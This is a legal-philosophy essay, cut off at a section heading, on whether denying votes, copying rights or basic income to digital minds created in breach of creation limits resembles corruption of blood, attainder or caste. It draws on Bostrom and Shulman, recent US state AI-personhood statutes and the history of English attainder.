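# Reduced legal status for digital minds created unlawfully, and the bans on corruption of blood, attainder and caste

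## Digital minds, limits on making them, and minds made in breach

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and has interests that matter for its own sake. It might be an advanced artificial intelligence or an emulation of a particular human brain. Philosophers and lawyers have begun to ask what share of a society's votes, income and resources such minds could claim, and whether the law should limit how many of them anyone may make. If there is a limit, somebody will break it and create minds unlawfully. One proposal would let those minds live but give them less than other digital minds have. They might have no vote, no right to copy themselves, or a smaller share of common resources.

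Older law restricts some similar burdens. The US Constitution bars "corruption of blood" as a consequence of treason. This was an English rule that blocked inheritance through a convicted traitor or felon, and so penalized the descendants. The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, statutes that punish identified people or groups without a trial. American courts have limited the penalties states may impose on children for what their parents did, and there is a broader principle against caste, the ranking of people by birth. The question is whether a reduced status for unlawfully created minds violates any of these rules or principles.

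Nobody has yet shown that a digital mind exists. The AI company Anthropic has described its own model's moral status as "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and argue that even a conscious one would have the wrong kind of consciousness to ground personhood. Forrest (2024), a former federal judge, is more sympathetic in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*. If nobody can tell whether an AI is sentient, she would resolve the ethical doubt in the AI's favor. The legal problem is what status such minds should have if they exist, so lawyers can work on it before that dispute ends.

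### Why copying strains rules that count heads

Physically, a digital mind is a set of files and the hardware that runs them. Anyone who holds the files and can pay for more hardware can run another copy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that human pregnancy takes nine months and produces a baby, while a copied mind is fully formed as soon as it runs. Manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output covers its cost, so population growth that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. If a mind and every copy of it each made one new copy a day, there would be more than eight billion of them after thirty-three days, given enough computers.

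Such minds might also be cheap to keep. They need no housing, food or transport, and computing has become far cheaper. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. They point out that in a shortage, this would be a powerful argument for giving the energy to the digital minds.

From here on, "copy" means a new digital mind made by duplicating an existing one and assumed to be a separate individual from the moment it runs. This assumption is debatable, and Shulman and Bostrom grant that an exact duplicate might instead be a second instance of the same person. But the trouble over votes and incomes comes from counting copies as separate individuals, since a second instance of a person who already has a vote would have no obvious claim to another.

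Digital minds would strain per-capita rules, which give each individual an equal amount of something, such as one vote or a universal basic income. These rules have worked among humans partly because nobody can produce new claimants in bulk. Suppose a fund pays ten million people $1,000 a month. If ninety million digital minds join and the fund stays the same size, everyone gets $100, which might keep a digital mind running but will not keep a human alive. Paying unequal amounts does not obviously help. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if the fund aims at equal benefit per dollar spent, the money goes to whoever lives most cheaply, buying a year of life for a digital mind instead of a day for a human.

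Voting has the same weakness, and the motive to abuse it is stronger. If digital minds were a large majority of voters, ordinary democratic principles would give them control of taxation, transfer payments and property law. That majority would not need to have views of its own. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) raises the possibility that a single company could concentrate political power in itself by creating very large numbers of digital voters.

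A rule that counts entities of any sort is weak against anyone who can make more of them at will. This difficulty also arises in company law, where it doesn't matter whether the entities have feelings. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank considers the effects of letting AI systems be legal entities with limited liability. A rule might require each entity to hold some minimum capital against the harm it could do. But because new entities cost almost nothing to make, an owner could split one business among many thinly funded ones, making the requirement ineffective.

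Some proposals would therefore control creation itself. Shulman and Bostrom judge whether a limit is fair by asking whether people would accept it for humans with the same powers. Suppose that anyone could pour garden waste into a reactor and take out a baby every few minutes. Some people would make enormous numbers of children they could not support, and any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Societies would probably restrict reproduction, perhaps by requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or by issuing reproductive permits under a quota. For exact duplicates of adults, Shulman and Bostrom add a rule that a person who makes copies must share one vote with them.

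A bond protects public funds but not elections, since a rich enough creator could pay for a million new voters and meet every obligation to them. A quota protects both, but some authority must decide who gets the permits. Vote-sharing removes the electoral advantage of copying digital minds without limiting their number. All of these measures have moral drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom concede that limits on how digital minds reproduce would, if applied to humans, infringe reproductive liberty.

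### Minds made in breach

Some creators will break any limit on making digital minds, because the minds can be copied cheaply and quickly, which is also why limits are needed. A firm with a licence for a hundred minds might start one more, a laboratory might run a brain emulation without posting the bond, or a thief might copy someone else's emulation and put it to work. Each would produce an unlawfully created mind, meaning a digital mind whose creator broke a rule on making minds and which did not itself take part in the breach. The creator can be a person, a firm or another digital mind. A digital mind that unlawfully copies itself presents a separate problem, because the copy remembers committing the offence and may itself be guilty.

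An unlawfully created mind may differ from a lawful one only in its paperwork, as the firm's hundred-and-first mind may differ from its hundredth. Shulman and Bostrom adopt the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It holds that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however each came to exist. Under this principle, an unlawful origin cannot lower a mind's moral status.

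The principle is about moral status, so it does not by itself entitle the mind to everything a lawful one has. A legislature that withholds a vote may sincerely say that it is not judging whose interests count. Officials who discover an unlawfully created mind could delete it, suspend it or give it the same entitlements as a lawful one. They could also let it live with fewer entitlements, as the same two writers later proposed for illegal copies. Whether this last option is consistent with equal moral status depends on how much entitlements can differ between minds of equal status.

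### Moral status, personhood and entitlements

Moral status, legal personhood and entitlements often do not go together among humans and companies. Moral status is how much a being's interests count for its own sake, regardless of the law. Legal personhood is a position within a legal system. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, takes the usual definition from the American jurist John Chipman Gray, for whom a person is a subject of legal rights and duties. Gray thought that either was enough, so a being with rights and no duties is still a person. Entitlements are particular things a person may have or lack, such as a vote, the power to make a contract or a claim to a benefit.

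An infant's interests count as much as an adult's, and an infant is a legal person who can sue through a guardian, but an infant cannot vote, make binding contracts or face a criminal charge. An adult foreigner living in the United States also has full moral status and is a legal person. The Supreme Court held in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* in 1886 that the Fourteenth Amendment protects resident foreigners. They still cannot vote in federal elections and may get less from the state, since governments are generally more generous with welfare towards their own citizens, as Shulman and Bostrom note. A company can own property, sign contracts and be liable for harm but cannot vote, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, though on the usual view it has no interests that matter apart from those of the people behind it.

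So neither equal moral status nor legal personhood guarantees equal entitlements. Forrest notes that American law has always had gradations among persons, and that some of them rested on "plain prejudice". The reason for each gap therefore has to be examined. Infants have no vote because they cannot yet use one, and foreigners have fewer entitlements because they usually belong to another political community. An unlawfully created mind would have reduced status only because of what somebody else did before it existed.

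On Gray's definition, a statute that gave such a mind even one right would make it a person, so lawmakers could not give these minds a few protections while avoiding the subject of personhood. Liebman sets out a rival account by the legal theorist Visa Kurki, who treats personhood as a bundle of "incidents". Some are protective, such as standing to sue, the capacity to own property and not being property oneself. Others are active, such as the power to contract and liability for crime. No single incident is necessary or sufficient. Kurki's account fits some awkward cases better than Gray's does. Anti-cruelty laws protect animals, yet courts do not regard animals as persons, and American courts held enslaved people answerable for crimes while mostly denying them the benefits of personhood. If Kurki is right, whether a mind with reduced status is still a person depends largely on how far its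 status is reduced. A mind that lacked only a vote would plainly be a person, while one that had only protection from deletion might have about the same status as animals do now.

### The law in 2026

No legal system appears to recognise a digital mind as having rights of its own. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, but this was a publicity gesture, and Sophia was essentially a chatbot. In the same year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, mainly so that they could be held responsible for damage they caused. No such status has become law. AI Frontiers reports that AI systems in the United States are not legal persons with independent rights and duties.

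Several American states have gone further and passed laws against the possibility. AI Frontiers counts bills in twelve states since 2022 and bans in four of them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The four statutes differ in kind, so counting them together can mislead.

Idaho was the first state to rule out personhood for AI. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), a section dating from 2022, provides that artificial intelligence, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood", while protecting the standing of companies and municipalities. Utah's law is the most thorough. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids any court, legislative body or rule-making agency of the state to grant legal personhood to an AI or to recognise it in one. Its definition of personhood covers the rights and obligations of individuals and of persons "other than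 an individual", so it rules out the kind of personhood companies have as well as the human kind. Unless the legislature amended this chapter first, a Utah statute giving unlawfully created minds a reduced status would arguably breach it, because even a reduced status would give them some legal standing.

North Dakota's legislators began with a prohibition, Liebman reports, but removed it before passage. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* instead gives a general definition of "person" for the state's code that excludes artificial intelligence. Tennessee's act of April 2026 looks similar. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), it clarifies that "person" in the state code does not include AI, software or any type of machine. Such definitions determine what existing statutes cover, but they don't prevent a later statute from explicitly giving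 digital minds rights.

More such laws may follow. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, The Regulatory Review reports. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported in September that a Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, is proposing that AI can be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability. An Ohio bill would declare AI systems non-sentient and stop them from owning property, but Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, judged in November that the state was unlikely to pass any AI regulation that year. The Regulatory Review objects that such laws close the question permanently, but that seems too strong, since all those now in force are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal. As AI Frontiers says, their main effect is to stop judges from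 deciding the question first.

### What the constitutional tests can ask

State statutes cannot determine what the federal Constitution means. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deny "any person" equal protection of the laws, and the federal courts would ultimately decide whether a digital mind is a person. The ban on bills of attainder does not use the word "person", but in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966) the Supreme Court read it as protecting individual persons and private groups, not states. No court appears to have ruled on a digital mind under either provision. If the courts decide that digital minds are not persons, a legislature could reduce their status or order their deletion, and these clauses would not protect the minds themselves.

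We can suppose that the threshold has been crossed and ask what the law would then require. Alexander and Simon (2026) do this for a related problem in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They take no position on whether to build AI systems that would merit natural personhood, but ask what American law should do if such systems come to exist and humans still want to be able to turn them off. Applying the ordinary rules on balancing rights and on fair procedure, they find that the law would allow reversible suspension in almost every case where safety called for it, but that permanent deletion would be harder to justify. On their analysis, the state could still impose some restrictions on AI systems with personhood, but it would have to justify each one and follow a fair procedure. Hoel and Aguirre would reply that AI should never be granted personhood, but that objection to the supposition doesn't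 affect the reasoning from it.

The other way is to set aside the word "person" and look at why the clauses exist. If corruption of blood was wrong because it made people suffer for a crime they had no part in, the same reason applies to any being that can suffer for another's crime, whatever it runs on. Shulman and Bostrom use a similar test when they ask whether a measure would be acceptable for humans in the same position. They warn, however, that digital minds may differ from humans in ways that affect how they should be treated, so a principle that fits a close duplicate of a human mind may fit one less like ours badly. This kind of argument would not give a court grounds to strike down a statute. It is meant for legislators, who can act on it without first deciding whether a digital mind is a person.

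## The case for fewer entitlements: votes, copying and resources

The idea of giving unlawfully created minds fewer entitlements than others comes from *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. In it, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that there could be "overriding practical reasons" for the law to discriminate between two beings of the same moral status. Their example is a mind that somebody has illegally copied a great many times. The copies might face limits on their political power that similar minds with a different origin would not face. Bostrom and Shulman reason that the limits would weaken the incentive to make such copies and would contain the effects if somebody made them anyway.

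They say no more about it, and they put forward the whole list "very tentatively". They mention only political power and mass copying. A law that took away the right to copy or a share of income would go further than they do, as would one that applied to a single mind made without a permit. But both of their reasons might also support these wider restrictions.

Deterrence has to work before the copies exist, and it depends on creators knowing the rule, expecting the state to enforce it and wanting what the rule takes away. A party that makes copies to win an election gains nothing if they cannot vote, but a thief who copies somebody's emulation to put it to work doesn't care whether it can vote. Containment works after the copies exist, even if the creator had never heard of the rule.

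Reducing the status of unlawfully created minds could deter their creators where the more direct penalties of fines and prison would fail. Elsewhere in their list, Bostrom and Shulman note that groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal would not fear personal punishment, so the law might have to aim its sanctions at the goal itself or at whoever created the group. Cancelling the copies' votes is a sanction aimed at the goal. It would defeat the scheme even if the creator had fled abroad or, being a digital mind, had deleted itself once the copies were running.

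### Equal moral status and unequal treatment

The same list contains the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, under which a being's origin makes no difference to its moral status. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (Bostrom 2001) had already listed it among seven short principles for people who might create such minds. Bostrom and Shulman can combine it with limits on illegal copies because they deny that equal moral status requires the same treatment in every respect. A doctor with one dose of a life-saving drug might give it to the younger of two patients, who has more to gain from it. Parents do more for their own children than for other people's. Neither the doctor nor the parents have to think that anyone's interests count for less.

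Treating illegal copies worse is harder to justify than favoring a younger patient or one's own child. The younger patient stands to benefit more, and the child has a special relationship with the parent, but an illegal copy may have the same interests and relationships as a lawful one. The reason for treating it worse is what other people would do or suffer if the law treated it equally. That reason seems to override the copy's claim to equal treatment without eliminating it, so the copy still has a fair complaint, and society may owe it something in return.

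In a related case, Bostrom and Shulman think society may owe compensation to misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals conflict with those their makers intended, for restrictions that protect the public. They think the case for compensation is especially strong when society can provide it after the danger has passed. They do not extend the point to illegal copies, but a copy that has done nothing wrong and threatens nobody by itself seems to have at least as good a claim.

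In the 2001 principles, Bostrom also argues that people have a moral reason not to act now in ways that will harm someone who does not exist yet. This seems to apply to a statute that assigns a lower status to minds not yet created, at least if the lower status harms them. Other reasons may outweigh this one, so the later proposal does not contradict it. But the state would need a good enough reason for each entitlement it withholds.

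It therefore makes sense to examine the vote, copying and resources separately. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle, as the legal theorist Visa Kurki does. They argue that societies can take it apart to suit different contexts.

### Withholding the vote

A mind under this restriction could not vote in public elections. It could still speak, publish, own property and call the police.

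Bostrom and Shulman propose that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Limiting the votes of illegal copies combines the two approaches, because the law regulates creation and departs from one person, one vote only for minds whose creators broke the regulation. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* identifies copying as what separates AI from every earlier candidate for personhood, and notes that the copies would all have essentially the same interests.

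Suppose a country has 1,000,000 voters, and a faction of 400,000 wants a law that the other 600,000 oppose. The faction loses with 40% of the vote. It then breaches a copying quota by making 300,000 copies of its members. If the copies can vote, the faction has 700,000 votes out of 1,300,000, or 53.8%, and the law passes although nobody has changed their mind. If the copies cannot vote, the faction still has 40% and the law fails.

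A compromise might give each copy a fraction of a vote. With half a vote each, the 300,000 copies would bring the faction to 47.8%, short of a majority. But the faction could make more copies. It would need just over 400,000 for a majority, compared with just over 200,000 if each had a full vote. *Debatable AI Persons*, an essay by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, considers giving an AI 15% of a vote if there is a 15% chance that it deserves full rights. At that weight the faction would need about 1.33 million copies. Fractional votes make a majority more expensive, but the faction will still make enough copies if they are cheap enough.

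The example assumes that the copies vote as the faction does. That is plausible at first, since a copy begins with the opinions of its original, but the two will have different experiences and may come to disagree. They are less likely to disagree if the copies are made shortly before the vote, because the copies will have had little time to change their politics. In one of the thought experiments in Schwitzgebel's *Strange Intelligence* (2026), from an excerpt titled *New in Draft*, a wealthy AI makes a million duplicates of itself just in time to register for the November elections.

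Losing the vote harms even a mind that is otherwise comfortable. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary AI called Emma, with a cognitive makeup like that of an ordinary adult human. Emma is subject to laws and economic rules like everyone else but has no say in them, though she seems to have much the same interest in having one as a human would. *New in Draft* similarly describes a duplicate called Shriya-2 as "not fully equal" with the AI who made her if she is stateless and voteless.

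Having no vote is a small practical loss for any one copy, because a single vote out of 1.3 million hardly ever changes a result. The loss is much larger for the copies as a group, who are 23% of the population in the example. They could not use elections to resist a later law that took away their income or their protection from deletion. They would have to rely on the goodwill of other voters, including 600,000 whom their creators had tried to outvote.

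*Debatable AI Persons* treats voting and reproduction as easier to justify withholding from AI systems than speech, travel or protection against robbery, assault and murder. Schwitzgebel's case rests partly on doubt about the systems he discusses, which may or may not be persons. That doubt is absent here, since an unlawfully created mind has the same moral status as a lawful one. But his other reason still applies, which is that if AI systems could reproduce easily and had full voting rights, the political effects could be enormous and unpredictable.

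### Withholding the right to copy

The second restriction would bar an unlawfully created mind from copying itself, even where a lawful mind could. This would keep the number of minds created by a single breach from growing. *New in Draft* considers a rule that lets every AI person divide only once a year, and notes that the population could still double annually, growing a thousandfold in a decade. At that rate, the faction's 300,000 illegal copies would become more than 300 million.

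The restriction on voting may not work without a restriction on copying. If the illegal copies had no vote but could lawfully make copies that counted as ordinary citizens, the faction would have to wait for only one more round of copying to get its majority. A legislature could prevent this by barring the illegal copies from copying themselves, or by making their voteless status pass to any copies they make.

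How differently the restriction treats unlawfully created minds depends on the copying rules for digital minds in general. Bostrom and Shulman think that freedom of reproduction needs adapting for any AI with a superhuman ability to reproduce, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. If every digital mind needs a permit to copy itself and permits are scarce, an unlawfully created mind loses only its chance of getting one, but it loses much more if lawful minds may copy themselves freely up to some number.

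Some people would regard never having descendants as a serious loss, and so might a close emulation of a human brain. Other digital minds might not care at all. Bostrom and Shulman warn that what is good for an AI can be very different from what is good for a human. But copying could matter to a digital mind for reasons unrelated to family. Moving to a new computer involves copying files, and Bostrom and Shulman think such a move can preserve what a mind values in its own survival. A carelessly worded ban could trap a mind on failing hardware or prevent it from keeping a backup. The law would have to forbid running a second copy alongside the first, while allowing storage and relocation.

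Digital minds may also earn a living by copying themselves. An accountant who can run ten copies can take on ten clients at once, and one who cannot will struggle to compete. So a mind that may not copy itself might end up poorer than a twin created lawfully, even if the law gives both the same income.

The interests of the minds that would otherwise be created give some support to restricting copying. If copies of an unlawfully created mind inherit its reduced status, each copy is another individual with fewer entitlements. *New in Draft* raises a related worry with the example of Shriya-1, who loves science and hates housework and might make a miserable duplicate to do the chores. Bostrom and Shulman would regulate AI reproduction partly to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough.

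### Reducing the share of common resources

The third restriction concerns public money and other shared goods. An unlawfully created mind might receive a smaller basic income than other minds, or none. Bostrom and Shulman say that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run". They do not propose this restriction, and they leave open what should happen to the income of minds created in breach of those limits.

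Let a fund of size F pay an equal income to N people. A group of a of them makes n copies, and each copy receives a share s of what an ordinary claimant gets, so that s = 1 is a full income and s = 0 is nothing. Counting each ordinary claimant as one unit and each copy as s units, there are N + sn units in all. The group and its copies hold a + sn of them. Together they receive:

F(a + sn)/(N + sn)

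Suppose the population is the same as in the voting example, with N = 1,000,000, a = 400,000 and n = 300,000, and the fund pays out $20 billion a year.

| Copy's share (s) | Each ordinary claimant | Each copy | Group and its copies | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $0 | $8.00 billion | $12.00 billion |
| 0.5 | $17,391 | $8,696 | $9.57 billion | $10.43 billion |
| 1 | $15,385 | $15,385 | $10.77 billion | $9.23 billion |

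Halving the copies' income removes less than half of the group's gain, which falls from about $2.77 billion to $1.57 billion. The general formula for the gain is F × sn(N − a)/(N(N + sn)). As long as there are copies and some claimants outside the group, the gain is zero only when the copies' share of a full income, s, is zero. The share and the number of copies, n, appear only as the product sn, so 600,000 copies on half income would give the group the same gain as 300,000 on full income. The voting example has the same structure, with a fraction of a vote in place of a fraction of an income.

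One weakness of this argument for giving the copies nothing is that copies cost money to run. At half income the group gains about $5,200 a year for each copy, so making a copy is unprofitable if it costs more than that to make and maintain. A state that knew the cost could deter this kind of fraud without cutting the payment to zero. It would have to keep revising the payment, though, because computing has tended to get cheaper.

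The calculation also assumes that the group benefits from what its copies receive. That would be true of a firm that controlled the copies' bank accounts, or of a movement whose members pooled their income. But copies are separate individuals and might spend the money on themselves. The original 400,000 would then have no financial reason to make copies, because copies receiving full income would dilute everyone's share and reduce the originals' own payments from $8 billion to about $6.15 billion.

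The deterrence argument is weaker for income than for votes. A faction gains from its copies' votes as long as they agree with it, but it gains from their income only if they transfer the money to it. The law could forbid such transfers, although it would be hard to stop copies from making gifts to people whose loyalties they share. The containment argument doesn't depend on transfers, because people outside the group lose $2.77 billion when the copies receive full incomes, whoever ends up with the money.

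A copy with no claim on the fund would have to earn enough to pay for its own hardware. Shulman and Bostrom warn in their 2020 paper that if firms keep producing digital minds for as long as wages exceed running costs, wages could fall towards machine subsistence. A mind earning that little would have no savings and might have to stop running if it lost its job. *Debatable AI Persons* argues more generally that having no property in a society based on property means depending entirely on the voluntary support of others, which might in practice collapse into slavery. Being excluded from a public fund is less drastic than being unable to own anything, but the difference may be small for a mind with no savings.

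Denying unlawfully created minds a basic income could encourage some of the lawbreaking it is supposed to prevent. It would deter creators who want a share of the fund, but it would make the minds more useful to creators who want cheap labour, because minds with no basic income would have to accept almost any terms. Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself to form "an enormous exploited underclass".

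A payment that covered only a copy's running costs might avoid the worst of this. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that non-discrimination need not mean equal incomes. Many welfare states pay extra benefits to disabled people, and few people think this is unfair. The state could likewise pay humans more if they need more than digital minds to survive. Suppose each copy in the example needs about $1,000 a year. A share of 0.05 would give it $985, and the group and its copies together would receive $8.18 billion, only slightly more than the original $8 billion. Almost all of the extra money would be spent on running the copies, but an employer would still benefit because it would not have to pay for their upkeep.

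Need supports lower payments to digital minds in general, but it doesn't justify paying an unlawfully created mind less than a lawful one of the same kind, because the two have the same running costs. The public also need not bear the whole cost of unlawful creation. One of Bostrom's 2001 principles is that those who create new beings are responsible for providing fairly for them. The state could therefore pay the copy and recover the money from its creator, if it can find the creator and the creator has any money.

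### Variants of the proposal

Bostrom and Shulman do not say how long their limits on illegal copies would last, whether the limits would also apply to copies of those copies, or how a legislature should describe the limits' purpose. These choices matter because mild and harsh versions of the same restriction could raise quite different legal objections.

A restriction may be permanent or temporary. Making copies wait a year to vote would stop a creator who wants their votes this November as surely as a lifetime ban would, but more patient creators could start earlier. *New in Draft* considers a seven-year wait, a typical period before immigrants can apply for citizenship, and concludes that it could still produce political chaos after a few election cycles. Eighteen years, the wait for human children, seems excessive for minds that are adult from the start.

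A restriction may be personal or inherited. A personal restriction applies only to the mind whose creator broke the rule, so a lawful copy of that mind would have full entitlements. An inherited restriction passes to every later copy. Inheritance stops creators from getting around the law by copying the restricted mind, but it burdens minds increasingly removed from the original offence, and this brings the proposal closest to a caste system. Some rules would avoid the choice, such as a single vote shared by an original and all its copies.

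Finally, a restriction may be meant to punish or to prevent. An unlawfully created mind took no part in the breach, so there is nothing to punish it for, though angry legislators might still want to hurt it to get at its creator. A preventive measure should fit the danger, so we would expect it to apply when the copies are numerous enough to swing an election or drain a fund, and to end when the danger does. If a firm with a licence for a hundred minds makes one more, it adds a single voter to an electorate of a million, and barring that mind from voting for life prevents very little.

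One reply is that small breaches add up. If ten thousand firms each made thirty extra minds, the result would be the same 300,000 copies, and a rule that ignored small breaches would encourage this. The reply is fair, but it relies on deterrence, which is hard to classify as either prevention or punishment. Deterrence aims to prevent future breaches, but like punishment, it works by imposing a loss on someone so that others take notice, and here the loss would fall on an innocent mind. Containment is easier to defend as prevention because it limits only the harm that the copies' own votes or claims would do.

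### Whether human rights suit minds that can copy themselves

All of this assumes that votes, incomes and reproductive freedom are the right things to give or withhold. Some writers doubt that these human categories suit minds that can copy themselves. Schwitzgebel argues in *Strange Intelligence* that frameworks of individual rights require stable, countable persons. The worry goes back at least to *How robots and monsters might break*, a 2015 blog post about a creature that can divide and merge at will. It might split into a million individuals, claim a vote and a welfare payment for each, and then merge back into one individual who has received all the benefits.

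*Artificial Persons* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the political philosophy of John Rawls. It argues that AI systems could qualify as free and equal persons if they could act from a sense of justice and could form and revise their own view of a good life. But it rejects simply extending to them the principles Rawls worked out for humans, because beings that can split, merge, restore themselves from an earlier version and survive indefinitely would have claims on society that are as valid as ours but radically different in content. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an example of a right that humans have never needed. Anyone with a saved copy of a digital person can "resurrect" them, so digital people might need a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would mean a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded.

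Bostrom and Shulman agree with much of this. They say that it would not always be appropriate to apply current human norms to digital minds, and that their own non-discrimination principles may need narrowing to be politically workable. When a critic found their list too anthropomorphic, one of them granted that reasoning by analogy probably works poorly here, but suggested that reasoning from first principles might be at least as prone to error. On that view, it makes sense to use both and hope to correct some of the mistakes of each with the other.

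This reply seems reasonable as far as it goes, but it does not address one way the objection affects the proposal. If one vote per head is a bad rule for minds that can copy themselves, it is a bad rule for lawfully created minds too. That is a reason to design different political rights for all copyable minds. It gives no reason to prefer a firm's lawful hundredth mind to its unlawful hundred-and-first, since both can split and merge in the same way. Only the two practical reasons, deterrence and containment, distinguish between them.

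Merging also makes a status based on origin hard to administer. Suppose an unlawful copy with no vote merges with its lawful original, who has one, and the resulting mind remembers both lives. If the merged mind can vote, merging lets an unlawful copy escape its status. If it can't, a lawful citizen loses the vote by merging with someone who did nothing wrong. A legislature could forbid such mergers, but that would add a fourth restriction, which would also apply to lawful minds.

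## Corruption of blood: what it was and what the ban covers

English law used to penalise the heirs of traitors and felons, partly to deter some offenders who did not much fear punishment for themselves but might hesitate if their crime would also harm someone else. The same reasoning supports reduced status for unlawfully created minds. The US Constitution forbids the old English penalty in cases of treason. Whether that ban bears on digital minds depends on what was wrong with the penalty, which in turn depends on how it worked.

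### How attainder worked

The English jurist William Blackstone, in *Commentaries* (1769), describes attainder as the automatic consequence of a death sentence for treason or felony. The condemned person was called "attaint", meaning stained. A guilty verdict alone did not cause attainder, because the convicted person might still show that the indictment was faulty or obtain a pardon. Once the court pronounced judgment, the law treated him as already dead, and he could not be a witness or act on anyone else's behalf. A judgment of outlawry against someone who had fled a capital charge had the same effect. But a traitor who died before judgment, or was killed in open rebellion, was not attainted, and his family kept his land.

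Attainder led to forfeiture and corruption of blood. A traitor forfeited all his land to the Crown for ever. The forfeiture dated back to the day of the treason, so anyone who had bought land from him since then lost it. For most other felonies, the Crown kept the felon's land for a year and a day, and then it returned to the lord from whom he had held it, which lawyers called "escheat".

Forfeiture could take only what the offender owned, but corruption of blood affected land he had never owned. He could no longer inherit from anybody or leave anything to an heir, and nobody could trace a claim through him to an earlier ancestor.

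The American judge Joseph Story, in *Commentaries on the Constitution* (1833), gives the example of a three-generation family. A grandfather owns a farm outright. His son commits treason, and the Crown convicts and executes him. The grandfather later dies, leaving a grandson. The Crown has already taken whatever the son owned, but it cannot take the farm by forfeiture, because the farm was never his. Ordinarily the grandson would inherit it in his father's place. But he has to claim through his father, who can no longer transmit anything, so the farm passes to the lord by escheat, even though neither the grandfather nor the grandson has done anything wrong.

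If the father had a younger brother, the farm did not go to him either. Although the grandson could not inherit, he blocked his uncle from inheriting because, as the elder son's child, he was still ahead of him in the line of descent.

Only Parliament could remove the corruption completely. The king could pardon the father, but this did not help a son who was already born, because the lord had acquired an interest in the land that the king had no power to give away. A son born after the pardon was free of the corruption, so brothers could have different rights depending on when they were born.

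### Why the law made heirs suffer

Blackstone justifies the penalty in two ways. First, a traitor has broken the original contract between king and people, so he loses the advantages of belonging to society, including one of the chief ones, the right to pass on property. Second, the penalty gives a man a reason to obey besides fear for himself, and it gives his relatives a reason to restrain him. Blackstone writes that "children are pledges to the prince of the father's obedience", and he cites a Roman lawyer, Aulus Cascellius, who boasted that he could despise the tyrants of his day because he was old and had no children.

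Bostrom and Shulman's proposal for reduced status would deter creators through their self-interest, rather than through love for their families as the old penalty did, so it would work even when the creator is a firm. Relying on self-interest also makes the proposal somewhat easier to defend, because the legislature need not want the mind to suffer. But an innocent individual would still bear the loss.

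One of Blackstone's foreign examples is closer to reduced status than anything in English law. The Golden Bull, a decree of the Holy Roman Empire, punished the sons of anyone who conspired to kill an elector, one of the princes who chose the emperor. It spared their lives "by the emperor's particular bounty" but took away all their property, their rights of succession and any chance of public honours. Blackstone called it a "merciless edict". The decree treated survival as a gift, and on that view the sons had little ground to complain about the rest. A legislature that spared unlawfully created minds from deletion but denied them a vote could make the same argument, although it would presumably not share the decree's stated aim of keeping the sons miserable.

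Story thought the usual justifications for corruption of blood "wholly unsatisfactory" because they concerned only the offender. He also made the practical objection that people who lose their rights through no fault of their own have little reason to be loyal to the government, and may be willing to serve anyone who promises to restore what they lost. This would be a serious worry with 300,000 copies who think alike and cannot vote. Story added that the prospect of sharing a traitor's estate had encouraged prosecutions for treason. A basic income fund would create a milder temptation if it excluded unlawfully created minds, because every other claimant would gain a little whenever officials found that a creator had broken the rules.

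### Abolition in Britain

Parliament took more than 150 years to abolish the penalty. Blackstone reports that after the union of England and Scotland, the Scots and the House of Commons wanted to end forfeiture and corruption of blood for treason, but the House of Lords resisted. Under Queen Anne, they agreed that both penalties would end throughout Great Britain when the Pretender, the exiled Stuart claimant to the throne, died. Before he died, Parliament extended the penalties until his sons had died as well.

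The law reformer Samuel Romilly succeeded in narrowing the penalty in 1814. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, he told the Commons that his bill would change only the rule that blocked descent and would leave forfeiture as it was, even if forfeiture hurt innocent relatives. Hansard's *Corruption of Blood* (1814) records that a member named Yorke opposed the bill and saw no need to alter an established law, though he objected less strongly to the change for lesser felonies. The act passed that July abolished corruption of blood for every crime except high treason, petty treason and murder.

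In 1825 the sponsor of a further bill, which concerned Scotland, told the Lords that his object was "to confine punishment to the guilty", not to reduce the punishment of offenders (Hansard). Section 10 of the *Inheritance Act, 1833* (Irish Statute Book) later allowed people to trace their descent through an attainted relative who had died before the land passed. This would have given the grandson his farm, unless the lord had taken it before 1834. In *America's Constitution*, the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar therefore dates the end of the English rules to 1834. The Forfeiture Act of 1870 ended attainder itself and the automatic forfeiture of a felon's property.

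### The treason clause and the Confiscation Act

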